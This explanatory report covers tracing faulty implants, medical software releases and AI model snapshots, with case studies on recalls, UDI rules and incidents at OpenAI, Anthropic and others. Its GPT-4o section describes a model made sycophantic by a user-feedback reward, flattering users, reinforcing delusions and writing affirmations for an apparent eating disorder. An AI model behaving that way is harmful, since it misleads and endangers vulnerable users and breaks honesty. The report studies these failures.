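Hospitals don't always track implants, even when they are required to. The organisation that accredits the VHA's hospitals requires them to trace every biological implant, such as a skin or bone graft, to a patient. VA OIG, the inspector general of the veterans' department, visited four facilities for an audit published in 2021. The facilities had failed to track at least 45% of the biological implants that staff reported using between October 2017 and March 2019. In a recall, they could have used their tracking records to find the recipients of at most 55% of those implants.

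The auditors found that the tracking, unlike the cardiac programme, had nobody in charge of overseeing it, no national policy on how to do it and no standard system. According to VA OIG, the VHA has since carried out several of the audit's recommendations, including adding an accounting code that may help it see which biological implants its hospitals have used.

The 45% figure is the closest thing to a recent American recording rate, but it covers only one kind of implant at four facilities, and it measures tracking in general rather than the recording of UDIs. National UDI recording rates for US and European hospitals are hard to find. European rules require hospitals to record the identifiers of class III implants, but that doesn't show how many do.

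Australia has a better measurement, although it too is for a register and not for UDIs. *Procedure-level data linkage to drive improvement in case ascertainment* compares the national breast device register with hospital admission data for the state of Victoria from 2017 to 2022. The register contained 20,494 of 25,905 first-time breast implant insertions, or 79%. Only 59% of the public hospitals that did such operations sent data, compared with 86% of the private ones, so many of the missing patients were probably at hospitals that sent nothing. The admission data made these calculations possible by providing a second, independent list of operations, without which a hospital can't tell how many patients are missing from its own implant register.

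Recording the code is also less useful if the recall notice doesn't contain it. In *Unique Device Identifier (UDI) Impacts on Recall Management Supporting Information* (2021), AHRMM, an American association of hospital supply managers, compared the official information about six large recalls from 2019. It listed lot numbers for four of the recalls and serial numbers for two. The association said that recall notices still made limited use of UDIs, although better recalls had been one of the main reasons for introducing them. It counted 17 kinds of information across the six recalls. If the maker supplied the device identifier, software could fill in nine of the 17 from the FDA's public database, so hospital staff wouldn't have to match product names by hand.

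### Reaching patients, and monitoring pacemakers from a distance

After a hospital has identified the affected patients, it still has to contact them. Bitar and colleagues interviewed 14 of the 34 patients who had received the ASR hip at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Some had first learned of the recall from an insurance claims firm that the maker had hired. Others got a letter with a hospital appointment or a call from a nurse, and one heard about it in the media. Several would have preferred to hear from the hospital first, because it could have answered their questions straight away.

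These patients were all on the hospital's list and had agreed to an interview, so their answers can't tell us how many others a recall might miss. But even a notification that reaches patients may achieve little. Fewer than half of those interviewed mentioned the risk of metal in the blood, although the hospital tested them for it every year.

Many pacemakers and defibrillators let doctors keep in touch with patients more directly. The implant sends data by radio, usually over no more than a few metres, to a transmitter in the patient's home or an app on the patient's phone. The data then travel over the telephone network or the internet to a monitoring system, which alerts the clinic by email, text message or telephone if it detects a problem. *Expert Consensus Statement* (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026), written for the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society, recommends following patients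 in this way when their device is under a safety advisory.

During a recall, remote monitoring lets doctors watch the suspect part of each implant. Suppose a maker announces that some batteries in a certain lot run down too early. The clinic can look for unusual battery readings among the patients with that lot and call in those who need attention first. The alternative is to bring everyone in more often, which Watanabe and colleagues consider cumbersome and inefficient.

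There is good evidence that doctors learn of problems sooner with remote monitoring. In the TRUST trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,339 patients with defibrillators to remote monitoring or ordinary clinic visits. With monitoring, the median delay before doctors dealt with an irregular heart rhythm was one day, compared with more than 35 days for patients who came in four times a year. The monitored patients also made about half as many visits, without any increase in deaths, strokes or surgery. In another trial, CONNECT, monitoring cut the median time from an event to a decision about treatment from 22 days to 4.6.

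These trials measured the response to heart problems, not the share of patients that a recall reached, so they support the use of monitoring in recalls only indirectly. Monitoring also doesn't work for everyone. Leadless pacemakers, which sit entirely inside the heart, could not send automatic alerts in Japan as of August 2024, so patients had to start each transmission themselves. With some other devices, doctors can take certain measurements only in person. A patient who unplugs the transmitter or moves out of its range is out of contact until someone notices.

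Artificial hips and breast implants have no battery or radio, so recalls for patients who have them still depend on letters and telephone calls.

### When the hospital closes or the patient moves

A card is most valuable when the hospital's record is gone, for example because a clinic has closed and nobody kept its files. The card may then be the only remaining record of the implant's lot number. The patient can check that number against the list in a recall notice, or ask any doctor to do it. This can also spare patients whose implants came from unaffected lots a needless scan or operation.

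An implant card helps only if the patient hears about the recall. Suppose that 1,000 people have implants from a faulty lot, and that their hospital has closed and its records are lost. If half of them see the news and 60% of those can find their number, 300 people will learn that they are affected. Another 200 will know about the recall but have no way to check, and 500 will know nothing. The 60% comes from the French trial, and the other figures are invented for illustration. Without cards, nobody could check, so 300 is a real gain. A surviving register with reasonably current addresses would almost certainly reach more than 300.

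When a patient moves, the old hospital may have the device's lot number but send the recall letter to the wrong address, and the new hospital has no record of the lot number. One participant in the American focus groups was thinking of moving to California or Arizona, and another's doctor had left within six months of putting in the device. The patient can show the implant card to the new doctor, who can copy the identifiers into the new hospital's records. If staff there can search a register by lot number, they can find the patient in a later recall even if the card is lost.

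## Medical software: a version number in place of a serial number

Hospitals can trace an artificial hip or heart valve if someone copied a number from its packaging. Software that a hospital or patient downloads has no packaging, and all copies of a release are identical. Regulators have therefore put the version number in the part of the UDI where an implant has its lot or serial number.

Under Annex VI of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the unique device identifier (UDI) of an active implant, such as a pacemaker, must include a serial number, and that of any other implant must include a serial or lot number. Software only needs something that identifies the release. The annex states that "unique" does not imply a separate code for every unit. If 400 hospitals install the same release of a program, all 400 copies have the same UDI.

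The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators agree on common rules, covers several cases in its guide to the UDI system (IMDRF, 2019). In one, a company sells its program on numbered DVDs. The version number goes in the lot field and the disc's number in the serial field, so the serial number identifies the disc, not the program. In another, the program is downloaded and has a lot number but no serial number.

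American rules lead to much the same result. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling requirements for stand-alone software* (2014) requires the production identifier of downloaded software to include the version number. The general definition of that identifier, quoted in FDA's *Unique Device Identification System* (2021), doesn't mention version numbers. The lot field is the natural place for the version, since the American definition of a lot covers devices with the same software version.

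Software that comes without a package has to display the code itself. In Europe, the code must appear as plain text on a screen that users can easily reach, such as an "about" page or the start-up screen. In the United States, it can appear at start-up, through a menu command, or both. Neither set of rules requires a barcode on the screen, so a clerk may have to type the code by hand. A program with no screen, such as one that converts images for other programs, must be able to send its UDI through an API. An AI model could do the same by returning its snapshot's identifier with every answer.

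### Three changes to one program

Suppose a company sells a program that measures lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that sometimes turn out to be cancer. A radiologist marks each nodule and the program calculates its size. Over three years the company fixes a bug, adds a new use and retrains the model.

Under the European rules, the company must assign a new device identifier if a change affects the software's original performance, its safety, its intended use or the interpretation of data. The annex gives new or modified algorithms, database structures and user interfaces as examples. Minor revisions need only a new production identifier. They include bug fixes, security patches, efficiency improvements and usability improvements unrelated to safety.

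| Release | What changed | Device identifier | Version in the production identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | – | A | 1.0.0 |
| Bug fix | Long reports no longer crash the printer | A | 1.0.1 |
| New intended use | The program also searches for nodules itself | B | 2.0.0 |
| Retrained model | The same task, with new weights | C, probably | 3.0.0 |

The first two changes are straightforward, but the new use may also require a change one level higher, in a code called the Basic UDI-DI. According to MDCG's *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), this code links software with the same intended purpose, risk class and essential design.

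(The guidance is less clear about version numbers. It lists a change of "version or model number" among the reasons for a new device identifier, although almost every bug fix changes the version number too. The two rules are compatible only if the first refers to major versions.)

The retrained model is harder to classify, because neither the annex nor the guidance mentions retraining. The screens, the intended use and the rest of the code stay the same. But the weights determine the measurements, so it makes most sense to treat new weights as a modified algorithm and assign a new device identifier. The company might disagree if its tests show no change in performance.

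Average scores could hide new errors. Suppose the old and new models each measure 940 of 1,000 test nodules correctly, an accuracy of 94%, but the new model corrects 30 of the old one's mistakes and gets 30 other nodules wrong that the old one got right. If those 30 new errors have something in common, such as the make of scanner, a hospital with that scanner could see a serious drop in accuracy after what the company had called a minor revision.

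For tracing, the choice between the two identifiers matters less than whether hospitals record the whole UDI. Suppose the bug fix introduces a fault, and 100 of the 400 hospitals have installed it. A search for version 1.0.1 finds those 100. If the records contain only device identifier A, the search returns all 400 hospitals, including the 300 without the fault.

American companies can ask the FDA to approve future changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. A retrained model covered by the plan can then go into use without a new application. It still needs a new UDI if it counts as a new version or model of the device, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

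### Options, upgrades and the missing record of installations

Two installed copies can also have the same UDI but behave differently. IMDRF gives the example of a CT scanner sold with a choice of diagnostic algorithms. A hospital can later buy and switch on another approved algorithm without changing the scanner's UDI. If that algorithm proves faulty, a search by UDI will also find scanners that never used it, so the manufacturer will need its own record of which hospitals bought the algorithm.

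For larger changes to an installed machine, such as an MRI scanner, IMDRF suggests that the manufacturer can supply an upgrade with its own UDI. The scanner's original code and the upgrade's code together identify the changed machine. Similarly, a company could identify a fine-tuned model by one code for the base model and another for the further training.

Neither method works unless someone records where each copy went. IMDRF says its guide does not specifically cover the deployment of medical software or the related UDI responsibilities. The European database must keep its entries for devices that are no longer on the market, so hospitals can still look up an old release. But the software section of the annex doesn't require anyone to keep a list of installations.

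### The recall of an insulin-pump app

On 12 February 2024 the American company Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of t:connect, a phone app that displays data from the company's t:slim X2 insulin pump and gives the user limited control of the pump. The iPhone version could crash repeatedly, with the phone's operating system restarting it each time. Each cycle added Bluetooth traffic between phone and pump, which drained the pump's battery. A pump that shuts down stops delivering insulin, and the user's blood sugar can rise to a life-threatening level.

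FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) puts the recall in Class I, the most serious category, and lists 85,863 recalled devices. By 15 April, 224 injuries had been reported, about one for every 380 devices, and no deaths.

Tandem could identify the faulty products by the app's version and the type of phone. In a statement in MD+DI's *Tandem’s Recalled Insulin Pump App Connected to 224 Injuries*, the company said that the recall did not include Android users and that the app was available only in the United States. The pump's serial number would have been a poor guide because the fault was in the phone app, so two identical pumps could behave differently if only one owner had an iPhone.

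Tandem began the recall on 18 March, five weeks after the release, and sent a letter to all affected customers on 26 March. The FDA's notice doesn't explain how the company identified them. In general, an app that connects to its maker's servers can report its version, which gives the maker a list that Shiley never had for its heart valves. Users could also check their version by tapping "About" in the settings.

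The letter asked users to install version 2.7.1 or later from Apple's App Store and to confirm on an online form that they had received the notice. It also advised them to charge the pump at the first low-battery alert, make sure it was almost fully charged before they went to sleep, and carry backup supplies. Even users who had not yet updated were in much less danger if they had a charged pump and a spare way to take insulin.

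The FDA's notice gives neither the number of people who returned the form nor the number who installed the update, so it is impossible to calculate what share of the faulty copies the recall corrected. Even if 95% of users had updated, about 4,300 would still have had version 2.7.

Version 2.7.1 also did not completely correct the problem. On 9 August Tandem warned that pump batteries might still be draining after the update, and Healio's *Tandem updates recall of mobile app causing rapid battery depletion* (2024) reports that the company emailed users of 2.7.1, including people who had done what the first letter asked. On 20 August, 147 days after that letter, Tandem released version 2.8.2 to correct the problem. Anyone who measured the recall's success by the number of people on 2.7.1 would have counted many of them as safe too early.

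(In European terms, the update is also difficult to classify. It was a bug fix, which would normally need only a new production identifier, but the bug affected safety, which would call for a new device identifier.)

The first injury reports gave little idea of the scale of the problem. When Tandem sent the March letter, it knew of one injury that had required medical intervention, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. Three weeks later the total was 224. The two figures may not count the same kind of injury, and the letter probably prompted some users to report injuries. A user whose pump battery went flat could easily blame the battery, and might not think of the phone until Tandem mentioned it.

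### When a supplier changes the model

Tandem controlled when its app changed, but a company that builds a medical device on someone else's AI model may not have that control. The model is often a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many companies adapt. The device maker sends requests to the supplier's machines, and the supplier may update the model while the device maker's code stays the same.

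The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), issued before a November 2024 meeting of its digital health advisers, compares foundation models with the ready-made software that device makers have used for years. A company that uses such software loses control over when the software changes but remains responsible for the device's safety. If the software is a foundation model, the company may also struggle to learn how the supplier trained it and on what data. At that time the FDA had not authorised any AI device with an "unlocked" model, one that continues to learn after release.

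Suppose a hospital uses version 4.1 of a program that summarises patients' symptoms, and the supplier of the underlying model changes it on 10 May. In June, doctors notice that some summaries leave out drug allergies. The program's UDI was the same before and after the change, so it can't be used to identify the suspect summaries. The European rules require a new device identifier when performance changes, but the device maker can't assign one for a change it doesn't know about. To find the affected patients, the maker would need the date of the change or, better, a log of which model snapshot produced each summary.

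On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It contains 26 questions for companies, doctors and the public, who had until 19 October to answer. The paper creates no new duties. According to the FDA's page for it, the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to adopt the ideas.

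The FDA's discussion paper treats an update by the supplier as a change to the device that someone has to manage. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from only documenting a change in the device maker's internal quality records to getting the FDA's permission before putting the change into use. In Question 24, the agency asks how device makers can detect and respond to changes that the supplier initiates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms.

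One idea is to repeat the tests the device passed before it went on sale. The FDA would look at the finished device, including its prompts and filters, because good results for the foundation model alone don't show that the device is safe. According to the law firm WSGR, a change to the underlying model could trigger a new round of tests. A change plan approved in advance may be less useful. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that such plans describe specific changes, while companies may struggle to predict how a generative AI system will change.

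But the device maker can repeat the tests after a change only if it knows about it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a way to detect changes without the supplier's help. The consultancy, which builds tests for device makers, asked the FDA in October 2024 whether running the same performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change.

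Such a test would detect a large change quickly but could take days to detect a small one. Suppose that a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 500 test questions correctly. Because of chance variation, its score will fall between about 465 and 485 on 19 nights out of 20. If an update lowers the chance to 94%, the expected score drops from 475 to 470, which is well within the normal range. The average over about ten nights would make the drop fairly clear, but doctors would have been using the changed model throughout. The test would also miss a fault that none of the 500 questions triggers, such as wrong doses of one rare drug.

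If the supplier gives each snapshot an identifier, the device maker can detect any change immediately, even one with little effect. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for fixed versions and advance notice of changes. Hall Render also suggests reviewing the terms on audit rights and incident response. A small device maker may have trouble getting these terms from a large AI company, because medical devices are probably a minor part of that company's business.

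The FDA's paper also suggests that developers of foundation models could give the agency confidential information in a voluntary "master file". A device maker could refer to the file in its own application with the developer's permission. The file might cover the model's known failures, the developer's commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available. It would not count as approval of the model for any medical use.

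The permissions might be the most useful part for tracing. If each device maker needs the developer's consent to use the file, the developer will have a list of companies whose devices rely on its model. A recall could start from that list, although it would leave out any device maker that didn't use the file. The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" information, and asks what would make the files useful.

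Binding rules will probably take some time. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for monitoring devices after release may require new legal powers. She also notes that current quality rules require companies to retest a released device when its design changes, but the performance of a generative AI device may drift without any separate change to trigger retesting.

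## Faults in models that the developer runs itself: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Claude in August 2025

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter its users, and OpenAI restored the previous version on its own machines in about a day. In August 2025 some users of Anthropic's model Claude began getting worse answers, and Anthropic took more than a month to find all the causes. The faults were in the software and settings of the servers that ran Claude, not in its weights.

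### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent the next two days watching user feedback and internal measurements, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model agreed with users too readily, and could feed their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

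The faulty version was therefore in full service for about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI didn't need any of their names or addresses to correct the model. The change to the system prompt reduced the danger until the real correction arrived, as Tandem's advice to charge the insulin pump early had done.

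OpenAI could have caught the fault earlier. In training the update, it added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, as one might expect if it flattered them. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the test and trial results, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

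OpenAI also released the update without announcing it, because it expected the change to be subtle. Since May 2024 it had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, all under the name GPT-4o, so users couldn't tell from the name which version had given an answer. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a simple list of changes and the chance to postpone or decline an update. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

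Rollbacks can also go wrong. In a 2026 outage, a configuration update stopped one of OpenAI's internal services from fetching user data. A rollback restored service, but a separate bug in the deployment system then disrupted it for customers a second time. A developer has to check that the old version is still running some hours after a rollback.

### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through two cloud services, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the model on three kinds of chip, which need different software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs that overlapped in time.

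The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers greatly increased that share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

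The second bug came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally chose a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

The third was the most obscure. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the likely ones. On the TPU servers, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others more precise 32-bit ones, so they could disagree about which token was the most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code, thought it had solved the underlying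 problem and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, and this shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. (The postmortem dates the rewrite to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.)

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that fitted it. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Even a complete record of the requests wouldn't have shown which answers the bug had affected, because repeating a request didn't reliably reproduce the failure.

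In all three cases, a search by snapshot would have been nearly useless. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, pointed out that Anthropic had always stressed that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. It had kept to this, and the version number was correct for good and bad answers alike. For the routing bug, Anthropic's figures show how many requests such a search would return for each one that had gone to the wrong server:

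| Where and when | Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong server | Requests found for each affected one |
|---|---|---|
| When the bug began, 5 August | 0.8% | 125 |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 6 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | about 560 |
| Google Vertex AI, 27 August to 16 September | under 0.0004% | over 250,000 |

To trace the affected requests more precisely, the developer has to log which group of servers handled each request and which version of the serving software they were running. Factory records of who welded each valve served the same purpose for the heart valves.

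The share of requests affected can also be a poor guide to the share of people affected. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the chances weren't independent. Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first, so some people had one bad conversation after another while their colleagues noticed nothing.

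This is one reason the bugs took weeks to separate. Users sent contradictory complaints, with different symptoms on different platforms, and the early ones looked like the usual negative feedback. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change.

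Users learned about the problem in stages. Willison quotes an early notice that described 56.5 hours of lower quality for some Opus 4.1 requests. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's status page, added Opus 3 on 12 September and linked to the postmortem on the 17th. A customer who checked only those 56.5 hours would have missed most of the period when Sonnet 4 was affected. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix reached all of Vertex AI only on 16 September and Bedrock on the 18th, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*.

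### A fault in the app around the model

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the products built around the model, mainly Claude Code. The weights and the servers were not at fault this time, and customers who sent their requests straight to the API were unaffected.

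| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What a log would need to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort, from high to medium, so that users waited less | The effort setting of each request |
| 26 March to 10 April | The app deleted Claude's earlier reasoning after an hour's break, and a bug made it do so again at every later turn | The app's version, or its instruction to delete |
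| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more | The version of the system prompt |

After the second change, Claude continued tasks without any record of why it had started them. Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests all missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

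The third change passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic then removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The nightly 500-question test in the earlier example would show a three-point drop on most nights, but only if its questions were of the kind the change affected, and those in Anthropic's first tests evidently were not.

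Anthropic corrected the second bug in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code. The faulty instruction came from the app, so anyone who kept an older version open presumably still had the bug, as Tandem's customers did until they updated. But each faulty request contained an instruction to the API to delete the earlier reasoning, so if Anthropic had kept the settings of each request, it could have identified the affected sessions without reading anyone's code.

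Instead, it reset the usage limits of all subscribers on 23 April. This is equivalent to a recall by product name, but the low precision hardly matters when subscribers are only being given free extra use.

The reset did little for people who had spent weeks doubting their tools or themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals had warned of dangerously poor code. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that programmers need a signal during such an incident, because an explanation weeks later comes too late for them to act on. The charge of silence is too strong for the first of the three changes, which Anthropic explained in the app at the time. It fits the other two better, although Anthropic couldn't have announced a bug before finding it.

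### What a log can answer

Developers can describe a fault very quickly when the requests fail outright. On 16 June 2026 Claude models began returning errors at 17:23 UTC. Anthropic posted its first notice six minutes later, and by 19:32 it could list the phases of the problem in *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). All Sonnet and Opus models had failed on about 10% of requests until 18:00, and Opus 4.8 had continued to do so until 19:20. (Even this may be incomplete. At 18:15 Anthropic had also reported errors in Haiku 4.5, which its final account leaves out.)

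Failed requests are easy to count because the server records them as failures, but it records a flattering answer or a program with a subtle mistake as a success. This accounts for most of the difference between the two hours in June 2026 and the more than a month in 2025.

Software can detect some bad answers without anyone reading them. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes how the Chinese developer Zhipu investigated garbled and repetitive output from its GLM-5 models in 2026. Engineers couldn't reproduce the fault until they imitated the heavy load on the live service, and then it appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests. To save time, Zhipu uses a fast helper program that guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. The engineers found that the text is probably garbled if the model accepts hardly any guesses, and probably repetitive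 if it accepts nearly all of them. Zhipu now stops an answer automatically when the model accepts too few or too many. This check wouldn't have caught GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, because that text was fluent.

To trace a fault in the weights, the customer can use the model name returned with the answer. In February 2026 a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed that it had become slower and felt different. He reported in *Ask HN* (2026) that he had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, but when he switched on the tool's log, the model field of the response contained `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, a dated snapshot of an older model. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* gives the likely reason. When automated checks flag a request as possible hacking, OpenAI may send it to GPT-5.2 instead. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small part of its traffic and was adding messages to tell users when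 it happened.

So a company that records only the model it requested may record the wrong snapshot, and it should store the name from the response instead. The same log line contained the time and a unique identifier for the response, which is the closest equivalent to a serial number in any of these cases. If the developer and the customer both keep this identifier, the developer can send a list of affected responses, and the customer can look them up without showing the developer any text.

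None of these fields shows which server produced the answer, so a customer couldn't have used them to find Anthropic's routing bug. Only Anthropic could find it, from its own records.

Privacy rules limit those records. At Anthropic, internal controls restrict when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This slowed the 2025 investigation because engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Developers also delete stored conversations after a time, and some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or answers.

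Anthropic published its postmortem on 17 September 2025. A developer in its position that deleted logs after 30 days would have had logs going back only to 18 August, and would have lost those from the first thirteen days of the routing bug. A fault that takes longer to notice could be missing from the logs entirely.

The developer can avoid much of this conflict by keeping two records. One contains the text, and the developer deletes it early or never stores it. The other contains only the time, the account, the response identifier, the snapshot, the settings and the server, and the developer can keep it for years if its contracts allow. With the second record it could tell a law firm that 40 of its requests in August had gone to the wrong servers. The firm would then have to find the 40 answers in its own files. (The second record still reveals who used the model and when, so some customers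 may object to that too.)

Neither kind of log shows who relied on an answer. Both record the account, which may belong to one student or to a hospital with 3,000 staff, but not whether anyone read the answer, believed it or passed it on.

### When the customer has users of its own

GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, offers its users models from OpenAI and other developers. On 5 March 2026 one of OpenAI's models failed on about 30% of Copilot requests for 18 minutes. OpenAI fixed the fault, and GitHub told its users in *Some OpenAI models degraded in Copilot* (2026) that the problem lay with its "upstream provider". In its final report GitHub called the model "GPT 3.5 Codex", but an earlier update on the incident lists it as gpt-5.3-codex. A customer who searched its records for the first name would probably have found nothing and concluded that it was unaffected.

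Errors from a provider disrupted Copilot again on 20 July. GitHub rerouted the traffic automatically and advised users to choose another model for the time being (GitHub, 2026). If some of the rerouted requests went to a different model, a customer's record of the model it had selected would not match the model that answered those requests that afternoon.

GitHub could see both faults itself because requests were failing. If the model had returned plausible but faulty code, GitHub would have relied on OpenAI to tell it, a bank whose programmers use Copilot would have relied on GitHub, and the bank's customers would have relied on the bank. Each company in the chain knows only its own customers, as implant makers and hospitals do.

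A developer's public status page is a weak substitute for passing a notice down this chain. In its first notice about *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, OpenAI listed three affected API services and said it was still checking how the problem affected users. This is reasonable a few minutes into an incident. But a list of services can only prompt a business to start searching, and the people who use that business's product are unlikely to read OpenAI's status page.

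In an invented example, a developer identifies 10,000 bad answers, all of which went to business customers. The companies that received 90% of them, or 9,000, read the developer's message and act on it. They have a record of which user saw the answer for 70% of those, or 6,300. For 60% of those, the user still has a working address and reads the warning. The warning therefore reaches users for only 3,780 of the 10,000 answers, even if the developer fully restored the old version on the first afternoon.

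### What the faulty version leaves behind

While the flattering GPT-4o was in service, someone testing ChatGPT pretended to have an eating disorder, said they embraced their hunger pangs and dizzy spells, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. Its answer included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* takes the exchange from a Bloomberg report. A user who asked in earnest would still have had the answer after OpenAI withdrew the version that wrote it.

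OpenAI could have searched for such people. It knew the dates, and it could have searched the conversations it still had for topics such as food, medicines or suicide and put a warning next to the old answers. Neither of its two posts mentions such a search, and all the improvements they list concern later versions. A search would have meant scanning millions of private conversations for signs of illness, which many users might have found worse than the flattery.

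The dates of the update would also have been a poor guide to who was harmed. A New York Times article about people whom ChatGPT's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode in July 2025. But *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's second post, notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while before the update made this much worse. A warning limited to those few days in April would have missed people harmed by an earlier version. It might also have reassured them, since OpenAI had treated an earlier version as safe to go back to.

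Faulty code is easier to trace than faulty advice. Programmers usually keep a dated history of changes to their software, so a company could list whatever its staff wrote with Claude Code between 26 March and 10 April 2026 and check it again. A newer model might do some of the checking. Opus 4.7 found the bug in Claude Code when Anthropic gave it the code changes that had introduced the bug and the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 did not. The company would still have to check each program it had already shipped and get its customers to install the corrected version.

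A model's answers can also carry a fault into its successors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, onwards. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI found the main source, an optional "Nerdy" personality. It had rewarded playful language when training the model for this personality, and the reward favoured goblins. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that the setting accounted for 2.5% of traffic and 66.7% of goblin mentions. A goblin was therefore about 78 times as likely in Nerdy traffic as elsewhere, which OpenAI could have found only from a log that included the personality setting.

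OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but the other third of the goblins had come from traffic that didn't use it, so removing it couldn't correct those. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that developers sometimes train models on the answers of earlier ones, so a habit they reward in one context can spread to others. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered training data that mentioned the creatures. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which also had the habit, and it had to add an instruction to its programming tool to reduce mentions of goblins.

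## The name deepseek-chat and other model names that change their meaning

When a developer announces that one snapshot of its model was faulty, its business customers have to work out whether they used that snapshot. Some will have recorded only a model name, which may not identify the snapshot. The *Change Log* of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists ten releases served under the single name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and December 2025.

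| Release behind deepseek-chat | First day | Days in service |
|---|---|---|
| V2-0517 | 17 May 2024 | 42 |
| V2-0628 | 28 June 2024 | 69 |
| V2.5 | 5 September 2024 | 96 |
| V2.5-1210 | 10 December 2024 | 16 |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 88 |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 150 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 32 |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | 7 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 63 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 144 |

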